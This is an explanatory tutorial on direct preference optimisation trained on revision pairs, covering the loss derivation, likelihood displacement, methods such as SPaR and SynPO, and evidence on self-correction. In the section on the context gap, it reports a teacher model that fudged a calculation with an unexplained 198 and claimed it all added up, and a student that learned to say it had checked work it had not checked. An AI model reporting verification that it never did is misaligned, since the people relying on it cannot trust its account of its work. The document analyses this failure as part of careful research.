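# Training a language model on its own revisions with direct preference optimisation

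## What a revision pair is and how DPO learns from it

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labelled as preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO needs neither the scoring model nor the reinforcement learning. Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it, and adds that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better in direct comparisons.

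One source of preferred answers is revision. The model makes a first attempt at answering a prompt, and a reviser, which may be the same model, a stronger one or a person, then improves it. The prompt, the first attempt and the revision form a revision pair, in which the revision is the chosen answer and the first attempt is the rejected one.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a revision pair. The prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is as an example for that table. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answered that Paris has two of the five restaurants, and one line later that it has three. GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, rewrote the answer. The rewrite keeps the outline and the verdict ("highly relevant") and corrects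 the count from two to three. It also adds unrequested praise of Paris as a culinary capital.

After training on this pair and thousands like it, the model should get the count right when it first writes the answer, without a reviser. Running the reviser on every answer would also fix the count, but it would require extra generation for every prompt for as long as the model is in use, whereas the extra work for training is done once. Training needs many pairs because the goal is for the model to read tables more carefully in general, not to remember this one.

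### The quantities DPO works with

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, which is absurdly small for any answer of normal length, so in practice everyone works with its logarithm, where the product becomes a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

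Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $\pi$ the policy, meaning the model as a probability distribution over answers. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −139. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely answer. Longer answers usually score lower because each extra token adds a negative term.

Preference data consists of triples, each containing a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In the usual method, a model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training to reproduce given answers) writes two answers to each prompt, and a human annotator picks the one they prefer. Rafailov and colleagues point out that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

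To learn from these picks one needs some account of how they arise. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, which is why the one term that nobody can compute later cancels out.

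The remaining ingredient is a measure of how far training has moved the policy. DPO compares the policy with a reference policy, a frozen model that is usually a copy of the policy from before training. For any answer, the log-ratio is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio over answers that the policy itself writes:

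$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence between the policy and the reference policy is zero when they agree everywhere. If the reference policy splits evenly between two answers and the policy has moved to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. It gets large when the policy often writes things that the reference policy would almost never write.

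### From the objective to the loss

RLHF and DPO start from the same goal, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights that training changes, $\mathcal{D}$ for the data that supplies the prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that a learned reward is accurate only on text like its training data, and that an unrestrained policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

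β, which some papers call the temperature, acts only during training, where it sets how strongly the reference policy holds the policy back. The sampling temperature acts only when a model writes text, where it makes the choice of tokens more or less random.

The objective has an exact solution, and Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives it line by line. Write the KL term as an average log-ratio, divide everything by β, and the objective turns into a KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore that distribution:

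$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. With β at 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases by a factor of about 2.7. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible.

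DPO gets round this by solving the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels. What is left gives the probability of each recorded preference in terms of the policy and the reference policy alone. Making the recorded preferences as probable as possible means minimising

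$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where the average runs over the pairs in the data, $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the revision), $y_l$ the rejected one (the first attempt), and $h_\theta(y)$ the log-ratio of an answer. The log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one is the margin, so the loss for a single pair is just $-\log\sigma(\beta\times\text{margin})$. In code it takes about four lines. The reference policy never changes, so a practitioner can compute its log-probabilities once, before training starts, and keep only one model in memory.

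### What a training step does to the pair

Writing $m$ for the margin, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so the difference in the brackets raises the revision's log-probability and lowers the first attempt's. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5 because the policy and the reference policy are identical at first, which makes every margin zero. It rises towards 1 for a pair that the policy orders wrongly relative to the reference policy, and falls towards 0 as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. The β in front scales the whole step.

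This example uses invented numbers to show what the loss does and doesn't control. Before training, the model assigns a higher probability to its first attempt than to the revision, as one would expect of text it wrote itself.

| State of the policy | Log-probability of revision | Log-probability of first attempt | Margin | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −140 | −120 | 0 | 0.69 |
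| Outcome A | −135 | −125 | 10 | 0.31 |
| Outcome B | −145 | −135 | 10 | 0.31 |

In outcome A, the revision has become more likely and the first attempt less likely, as intended. In outcome B, both have become less likely, but the first attempt's likelihood has fallen further. The loss is the same in both cases, so the formula does not rule out outcome B, which is called likelihood displacement.

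Even after outcome A, the first attempt is still $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely than the revision. The two would become equally likely only when the margin reached 20, and by then the weight on this pair would have dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the same effect on real data. They trained a Mistral 7B model at β = 0.1 on a public set of answer pairs scored by GPT-4. On held-out pairs, the better answer had the higher log-ratio 72% of the time, but the trained model gave it the higher probability just under 50% of the time, up from 43.5% before training.

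The update is useful only if it carries over to new answers, and that seems to depend on how well the model does the task before training. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) trained a translation model on machine translations paired with human corrections, using IPO, a close relative of DPO. For English to German, which the model already handled well, IPO alone did about as well as SFT on the corrections. For English to Russian, which it handled badly, IPO alone raised a quality score from 65 to 73, while SFT raised it to 94. SFT followed by IPO did slightly better. A pairwise loss re-ranks answers that the model can already produce, and if both answers in a pair are very unlikely at the start, they can remain unlikely.

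Both versions in the restaurant pair open with the same fifteen words. Their contributions to the margin cancel exactly, because the tokens and everything before them are identical. The versions first differ where "we can use" changes to "let's consider", and the corrected number comes later. No term in the loss singles out the correction, so the change of phrasing and the praise of Paris are also part of the training signal. This is why D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue for revisions that change little beyond the error.

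### Where the method came from

Training a model on its own revised answers is older than DPO. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then appended a fixed instruction to identify what was harmful in that answer, and the model wrote a critique about invasion of privacy. They next instructed it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the model's revision advised against hacking the wifi.

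Each round used one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and the researchers collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts. They report that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. To score the answers, they used preference models (models that predict which answer people would prefer) trained on human feedback. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, though Bai and colleagues warn that high scores are less reliable. Helpfulness scores fell, so whether a revision was better depended on which quality was wanted. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers. Leaving out the critique gave worse results with small models and made little difference with large ones.

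Bai and colleagues used these revisions only for SFT, fine-tuning a pretrained model on the revisions from all the rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. For the preference stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two new answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model picked the less harmful one according to a principle. They trained a preference model on those picks and on human labels for helpfulness, then used it as the reward for reinforcement learning. They never paired a revision with its own first attempt as the rejected answer. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* also keeps the revisions separate from the preference data.

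Later accounts sometimes merge them. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), an open recreation with a Mistral 7B model, ran DPO with the revision as the chosen answer and the initial response as the rejected one, and credited the Anthropic paper with suggesting this. Its safety test can't show what DPO contributed, because the model trained with SFT alone and the one trained with SFT and DPO both avoided undesirable output on all ten hostile prompts. In the same month, *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs* (2024) proposed a similar pairing, but a teacher model wrote both versions and a separate student model learned from them.

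*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes a large production pipeline that included human editing. Annotators compared answers from two different models and rated how strongly they preferred one. They could then improve the preferred answer by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback and having it revise its own answer. Some of the data therefore had a three-way ranking, with the edited answer above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. The report is only a partial precedent for DPO on revisions, though it is often cited as one, because it describes this ranking under reward modelling and does not state whether edited answers were used as the chosen answers in DPO.

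*Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) still uses the plain form of the method, applying it to models that answer questions about images. The rejected answer is the model's initial response, in which a verification step has found a hallucination, and the chosen answer is the model's own corrected version. The DPO loss is unchanged.

### Where the label comes from

In ordinary preference data, someone judges two existing answers. Berger and colleagues point out that editing reverses this order, because the editor sets out to improve one text and produces the second as a result. The revision is labelled as preferred because it was meant to be better, and nobody compares the two texts afterwards. The method therefore assumes that the edit succeeded.

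There is a case for labels of this kind when a professional revises a translation, because the professional has usually found something definite to correct. Choosing between two plausible translations can be less reliable. Berger and colleagues cite earlier work in which people making that choice agreed with each other less than people giving ratings on a five-point scale. The assumption that a revision is better than the original is much weaker when a model is told to improve its own answer. *Self-Correction is More than Refinement* (2024) reports that one self-correction prompt cut a vision-language model's accuracy on a test of real-world images from 61.7% to 38.6%. Labelling all those revisions "preferred" would have trained the model towards its new mistakes.

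A revision pair can also contain no preference, because the editor may change nothing. In the English-to-Russian data of Berger and colleagues, editors left 57% of the machine translations unchanged. When the two versions are identical, the margin is always zero, so DPO learns nothing from the pair.

A subtler difficulty is that the label never varies. The Bradley-Terry model describes judges who sometimes disagree, but each revision pair is compared only once, and the revision is preferred by definition. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between the revision and the original grows. Berger and colleagues chose IPO for this reason, since its loss is lowest at a fixed, finite margin.

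Even a correct label can fail to help. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a translation model using human corrections of an older, weaker system's output. The corrections were better than the old output but, on most counts, worse than what the new model already wrote. Plain DPO on 24,000 such English-to-Hindi pairs left the share of segments passing all seven quality checks almost unchanged (−0.4 percentage points, well within the noise). A loss designed for outdated pairs raised that share by 14.9 points on the same data, so the corrections did contain something worth learning. The usual argument for revision pairs rests on the unstated assumption that the rejected answer is on-policy, meaning that the model being trained wrote it.

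The first step is therefore to make the pairs, preferably from the current policy's own first attempts. The second is to check them, because DPO treats every label as correct and no later setting can repair a wrong one. The third is to drop pairs that fail the check and pairs whose answers are identical or differ in ways that have little to do with the improvement. The fourth is to train, with a reference policy and a β that suit the data. The last is to inspect the result by reading first attempts on new prompts and by plotting the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers separately, since the loss curve looks the same for outcome A and outcome B.

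## Producing the first attempt and its revision

Making revision pairs takes six steps. None is difficult, but carelessness at any step affects what the model learns, because DPO increases the probability of whatever the revisions share and the first attempts lack.

1. Sample several first attempts at each prompt from the current policy. A single sample will usually miss a fault that appears one time in four. A higher sampling temperature makes the samples more varied.
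2. Pick the attempts that have a fault, using a checker where the task allows one and a judge where it doesn't. If an answer was already right, the reviser can only leave it alone or spoil it.
3. Obtain feedback that identifies the fault.
4. Give the reviser the prompt, the attempt and the feedback, and ask for a corrected answer that leaves everything else as it was.
5. Strip the critique, any planning notes, and phrases such as "here is the improved version".
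6. Store both texts as answers to the original prompt. The feedback and the instruction to revise stay out of the record, and so does any hint that went into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message).

Stripping introductory phrases from the revisions matters because, if half of them open with "Here is the improved version" and no first attempt does, the model can easily widen the margin between the two by learning that phrase. It helps to ask the reviser for a format from which a program can extract the answer. In *SPaR*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) had their reviser write its reflections first and then put the finished answer between start and end markers.

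Automatic filters can remove some of the flawed pairs. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, ran DPO on pairs in which the model wrote the chosen answer with a hint and the rejected one without it. They discarded a pair if the chosen answer was more than 2.5 times as long as the rejected one, began by copying the question, or contained a stray speaker label. They also discarded any chosen answer that a standard program could compress to under 15% of its original size, a sign of repetition.

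### Choosing a reviser and its feedback

The simplest reviser is the policy itself. This takes little more compute than a second round of sampling, and the revisions stay fairly close to text the policy might have written anyway. But the policy adds no new knowledge, and it may not detect a fault even when the feedback points to it. Its revisions can then be much worse than its first attempts, as with the vision-language model that lost 23 points of accuracy by correcting itself.

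Fine-tuning a copy of the model on example revisions makes it more reliable at this one job and keeps its style near the policy's. The examples have to come from somewhere, usually a stronger model. (A model trained to revise can also be the end product, if the aim is to correct answers in use.)

A stronger model can do the revising. Of the three options, it is the most likely to get the correction right, but it also adds its own habits of phrasing, like the praise of Paris that GPT-4-turbo added to the restaurant answer. CLAIR, the method that produced that pair, prompts the stronger model for minimal edits to limit this. People are slower and more expensive, and worth the money mainly where they have knowledge the available models lack, such as a client's terminology or a company's house rules. The revision still has to be checked, whoever makes it, and in Refine-n-Judge the same model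 does both the revising and the checking.

The type of feedback is a separate choice, and it can be a written principle, a checker's output or a free critique. A written principle, of the kind Bai and colleagues used, suits qualities such as harmlessness or tone, which have no answer key. Because it is the same for every prompt, it can't reveal the answer to a particular question, but it also can't identify the fault in a particular response. A checker's output is specific and is correct about what it tests, such as whether a summary exceeds a 100-word limit. It covers nothing else, so the reviser may meet the limit by cutting important content. A free critique can address faults that nobody listed in advance, but it can also be wrong.

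A hint is a short pointer towards the correction. Zhao and Li (2025), in *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)*, used hints with models that describe images. An external model such as GPT-4V compared the policy's first attempt with a reference description and wrote a hint, for example that the policy should focus on the colour of an object. The policy then answered again with the hint in its system prompt. Zhao and Li prefer this to a complete rewrite because the wording remains the policy's own. They argue that the reference description would make a poor chosen answer because the policy would almost never write it and its log-ratio would become large and negative.

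Zhao and Li call the resulting pairs strictly on-policy, which is an overstatement. The policy wrote the chosen answer with a hint that it won't have later, and they themselves add a loss term that pulls the unhinted answers towards the hinted ones. A second answer written from a hint is also a fresh draft, so it can differ from the first in many ways unrelated to the fault.

### SPaR from start to finish

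Cheng and colleagues wanted models to follow instructions with several constraints, such as writing a story that ends with a given sentence. If a preference pair consists of two separately sampled stories, one may retell Little Red Riding Hood and the other Hansel and Gretel, so their whole plots differ when only the last sentence matters. Creating the second story by revising the failed one avoids this difference in plot.

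The method uses two models that start from the same base: an actor, which answers prompts, and a refiner, which judges and revises the answers. For the smaller models, both began with SFT on data from GPT-4o-Mini. The actor learned from 8,000 answers, and the refiner from about 9,000 judgements and 3,000 corrections that changed as little as possible. Three rounds of self-play followed, each with 10,000 prompts, and a round went like this:

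1. The actor samples several answers to each prompt.
2. The refiner judges each answer five times, and the majority decides whether it follows the instructions. One judgement from the winning side, picked at random, serves as the feedback.
3. For an answer that fails, the refiner writes several revisions and judges each of them. If none passes, it revises the revisions, which produces a tree with the first attempt at its root. The search stops when a revision passes or a budget of 15 runs out.
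4. The first attempt and the passing revision form a pair. The actor trains on about 5,000 such pairs for one epoch, using DPO with β at 0.1 and a small SFT term on the chosen answer (weight 0.1) to keep training stable. The reference policy is the actor as it stood at the start of the round, so every round has a fresh one.
5. The refiner trains too, using SFT on the judgements that agreed with the majority and on the final step of each successful revision.

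Tree search succeeded more often than the simpler revision methods. On 200 test cases, with GPT-4o as the judge, a single revision succeeded 69.5% of the time. Repeated revision along one line reached 71.0%, and taking the best of several revisions reached 74.0%. Tree search reached 79.0% on the same budget, with an average of fewer than four expansions per case. The five-way vote helped much less, raising accuracy on a standard judging test by under one percentage point compared with a single judgement.

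Cheng and colleagues measured the actor on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as word counts and required keywords. Each score is the average of the results from four ways of counting successes.

| Model | Original | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 65.8 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 75.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 77.9 | 78.0 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
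| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 74.2 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 83.4 | none | 84.9 | 85.8 | 86.1 |

The 8B model ended slightly above GPT-4-Turbo's score of 81.3, a strong result in 2024. Every model improved in every round, and the 8B model made more than half of its self-play gain in the first. Its average score on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding barely changed during self-play (69.3 before, 69.2 after).

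The ablations compare the final 8B model with versions trained without one component. Without refinement, the share of IFEval prompts with every constraint met fell by 2.6 points, and the score on FollowBench, a test with more subjective constraints, fell by 3.1. Removing tree search lowered the two scores by 2.0 and 1.7 points, and removing the repeated rounds lowered them by 0.9 and 2.0. Refinement therefore mattered most, but 2.6 points is only about 14 of IFEval's 541 prompts, and some of that could be chance. With a similar amount of training data, SPaR reached 81.8 on IFEval, while self-rewarding and meta-rewarding, two methods that judge independently sampled answers, reached 79.3 and 79.9.

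Two artificial tasks give cleaner evidence that irrelevant differences between the chosen and rejected answers harm training. In one, the model had to repeat a letter a given number of times, in upper or lower case. Every rejected answer had the wrong number of lowercase letters. The chosen answers all had the right number, but they stayed in lowercase in the refined pairs and switched to capitals in the "interfering" pairs. With the interfering pairs, the model quickly started using capitals and learned less about counting. In the other task, a story had to begin and end with given sentences, and the rejected story lacked one of them. Training helped when the chosen answer added the missing sentence to the same story, but it left the model worse than before when the chosen answer supplied that sentence in a different story.

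The weak point is that the refiner itself decides whether a revision passes. The third-round refiner succeeded on 90.5% of the test cases by its own judgement, but on 79.0% by GPT-4o's. At least 11.5% of the revisions therefore passed the refiner's check but failed GPT-4o's, and pairs like those go into DPO with the revision marked as better.

### Self-improvement or distillation

Papers in this area use "self-improvement" loosely. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an automated loop that runs without continuous human supervision, and explicitly allows teacher models inside the loop. That definition is reasonable for a survey, but a practitioner also needs to know where the new ability comes from. If a stronger model writes the revisions, the policy may just be learning to imitate that model. This is distillation, and there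 are simpler ways to do it.

SPaR combines self-improvement with help from a stronger model. Its smaller models were first fine-tuned on data from GPT-4o-Mini, and this initial SFT accounted for 8.3 of the 18 points Mistral gained. The 70B model is the best evidence for self-improvement. It produced both the first attempts and the revisions without this initial SFT, and its score still rose from 83.4 to 86.1, although a strong model had helped to write the prompts.

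The revisions are less clearly the model's own in SynPO, the method described in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2024). In each round, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the initial model as a "response improver", using examples built from 18,000 seed prompts. The input was a prompt with the current policy's answer, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo's answer to the same prompt. They then used the improver to revise the policy's answers to 50,000 new prompts, and a small scoring model to select the pairs of original and revised answers with a clear gap in quality.

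SynPO differs from training on plain revision pairs with DPO in two ways. The rejected answer came from the initial model, even when the improver had revised a later model's answer, because each round restarted training from the initial model. SynPO also used the SimPO loss, which is related to DPO but has no reference policy.

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Over four rounds, Llama-3-8B's win rate rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, 23.4%, 28.6% and then 32.1%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.6% to 34.0%. Sampling five answers and pairing the best with the worst gave win rates of only 14.2% and 11.6%, respectively, after four rounds.

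However, the sampling baseline was not trained on GPT-4 Turbo's answers. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama directly on the 18,000 seed answers, it reached 20.1%, and adding preference training on the same seed data raised this to 24.6%. So about 19 of the 27 points could be gained without a reviser. Some of the remaining gain may be a matter of style, since the judge was also the model whose answers the improver had learned to imitate. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral's score fell from 34.7% to 31.1%, while Llama's rose from 51.9% to 55.7%. Dong and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to its much smaller scoring model, which was worse at filtering out wrong answers.

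In *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, attempts an arithmetic problem. If the answer or the format is wrong, a much stronger teacher model (Amazon's Nova Premier or DeepSeek-R1) writes feedback and then rewrites the solution. The teacher tries again if the rewrite fails the same check. The student trains with DPO on the pair of attempt and rewrite, and with SFT on the correct solutions. The run used 700 problems and one GPU, and cost about $21.

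With Nova Premier as the teacher, the student's score rose from 83.1% to 88.3% on GSM8K and from 62.4% to 63.6% on MATH 500, a set of competition problems. On the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, its score fell from 20.0% to 16.7%. The paper's headline AIME figure of 30.0% comes from the version with DeepSeek-R1. AIME has thirty questions, so these two results differ from the original 20.0% by one and three questions respectively.

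On held-out problems with four-digit answers, the untrained student scored 73.0%. DPO alone raised this to 75.5%, SFT alone to 80.0%, and the two together to 86.5%. Without the written feedback, the full method reached only 78.0%, so the feedback seems to have been worth generating.

Wang and colleagues also compared revision with distillation by fine-tuning a copy of the maths version of Qwen on the teacher's own solutions to the same 700 problems. This copy matched the full method on GSM8K (90.5% against 90.1%) but trailed on MATH 500 (58.6% against 71.6%). Correcting the student's own attempts therefore helped on MATH 500, though most of the gain came from SFT on the corrected solutions, which reached 70.4% without DPO.

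### The context gap

The reviser is given the prompt $x$, the first attempt $a$ and the feedback $f$, so it samples the revision from $\pi(y\mid x,a,f)$, whereas DPO trains $\pi(y\mid x)$. This mismatch remains when the revision is stored under the original prompt, though it is no longer visible in the data.

The gap is often harmless. For example, the correct number of Paris restaurants could be counted from the table in the prompt, so a model given only the prompt can learn to count more carefully. The gap causes problems when the revision contains information that the model can't get from the prompt or its own knowledge.

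Suppose a user asks how old a small footbridge is, and the model answers that it doesn't know. The critic has an answer key and writes that the bridge dates from 1874. The revision states the year confidently, a judge with the same key approves it, and the pair goes into the training data. The model might memorise the year from one such pair. Training on thousands of pairs about different bridges and churches teaches it more generally to give a definite year rather than admit ignorance. It will then make up years for bridges it knows nothing about, even though every revision in the training data was true.

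The rewriting prompt in *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat* includes the correct answer and an instruction to the teacher to write as if it didn't know it. For one problem, whose correct answer is 3955, the teacher made a mistake in its rewrite and got 3757. It then added 198, a number that appears nowhere in the problem, to reach 3955 and claimed that everything added up. Because the final number was right, the rewrite became a chosen answer. A student that sees only the problem cannot derive the 198, but it can learn to adjust a result and then vouch for it. Wang and colleagues checked 164 examples by hand and found 23 in which the first accepted rewrite reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. After further rounds of correction, 8 of the final rewrites still did.

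The same prompt gives the teacher sample endings in which the solver claims to have checked the work. Late in training, the student multiplied 92 by 79, got 7168 instead of 7268, and ended with one of these samples: "I think I've checked through all the potential mistakes now." Wang and colleagues present this as an example of improved self-monitoring. It looks more like an effect of the context gap. The teacher could say it had checked because it had the answer, and the student learned to say the same thing without checking.

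Broader evidence comes from on-policy self-distillation, in which a model writes a solution from the question alone and a copy that also sees privileged information, such as a worked solution, scores it token by token. The loss differs from DPO's, but the student likewise learns from a model with information it lacks. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave the informed copy a full solution, a plan or a list of subproblems. This raised the copy's success rate on 725 competition problems from 76.4% to between 95.9% and 99.4%. But the students that learned from it scored 56%, 56% and 63% on AIME 2025, below the 66% baseline.

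That drop alone proves little. In their review of the method, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) warn that two random seeds can differ by as much as fifteen points on a test this small. The students' outputs are stronger evidence, because they included phrases such as "the given solution" even though the students were given only the question.

Du and colleagues also looked at where the informed copy's predictions differed from the student's. About 3% of the tokens accounted for 52% of the total difference in log-probability. They had the informed copy continue the text from the points where the predictions differed most, and within 16 tokens they counted 507 explicit references to the hidden material and only 64 recognisable signs of a correction.

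A similar measurement could work for revision pairs. For each token of the revision, compare its log-probability with and without the feedback in view:

$$g_t=\log\pi(y_t\mid x,a,f,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,a,y_{<t})$$

The first attempt stays in both contexts because otherwise every phrase the reviser copied from it would get a large $g_t$. A large $g_t$ marks a token that depended on the feedback. The token may be part of a leaked fact or of the correction one wanted, so somebody has to read the marked passages, but that is much less work than reading every revision. Searching for phrases like "the given solution" takes even less work, but it finds only revisions that openly refer to what the reviser was given and would have missed both the 198 and the 1874.

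Discarding pairs by a score of this kind has helped only a little so far. Huang and colleagues measured how much each hint changed the probability of the model's unassisted answer. They kept the half of the pairs with the smallest change, partly because a hint with a large effect may contain the solution. After one round of training, Qwen3-8B averaged 34.96 across seven measures with this filter, 34.65 with no filter and 34.04 with the other half of the pairs. It averaged 33.95 before the training.

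It seems better to keep the answer out of the feedback. Du and colleagues got better results when they showed the informed copy only the steps that the student had reached and the next ones within reach. Their students solved 72.5% of problems across four competitions within eight tries, against 65.8% for the standard method, although the new method also changed the order of the problems and the weight on each token. The equivalent for revision pairs is to tell the reviser that the third line has a sign error but leave out the final result. With code, an error message is usually safe, but a failed test that prints the expected output may not be, because the reviser can copy that output into the program.

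Some corrections depend on outside information, however the feedback is worded. If the model will have that information when it is deployed, say from a search tool or an attached file, the stored prompt should include it, and the first attempt should come from that longer prompt too. If it won't, the revision should be one that the model could honestly give without the information. In the footbridge example, the model would say that it doesn't know the year and suggest where to look.

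## Checking that the revision is better

A model told to improve an answer may change it even if it did not need changing, so a revision is not necessarily better than the original.

### How often revision makes answers worse

Early evidence suggested that revision can make a model's answers worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, so a model asked to reconsider can easily switch to one of them.

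Earlier papers had reported gains on the same tests, but their experiments stopped the model from revising as soon as its answer matched the answer key. With that rule, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. The rule kept the model from changing answers that were already right and, on CommonSenseQA, which is multiple-choice, gave it extra guesses.

Huang, Chen and colleagues traced another reported gain to a weak first prompt. The task was to write a text using a long list of concepts, and only the revision prompt stated this requirement in full. When they moved the full instruction into the first prompt, first attempts scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. A clearer prompt might fix the first attempts on its own, which is worth checking before building revision pairs.

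Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually suited to self-correction, such as those with answers that split into parts the model can check one at a time. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback or large-scale fine-tuning. They concluded that the bottleneck was feedback, because models could often fix a fault once something had pointed it out.

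Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly agrees that the bottleneck is finding the errors, though newer models do less damage when they revise. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) built *RefineBench*, a set of 1,000 problems in 11 domains, each with a checklist of about ten items that an answer must satisfy in full to pass. Over five turns of unguided revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5's from 27.5% to 29.1%. When the researchers told the models which items they had failed, Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. That gain is partly due to using the same checklist for the feedback and the score. Still, the gap between guided and unguided revision shows that these models can make corrections they don't find for themselves.

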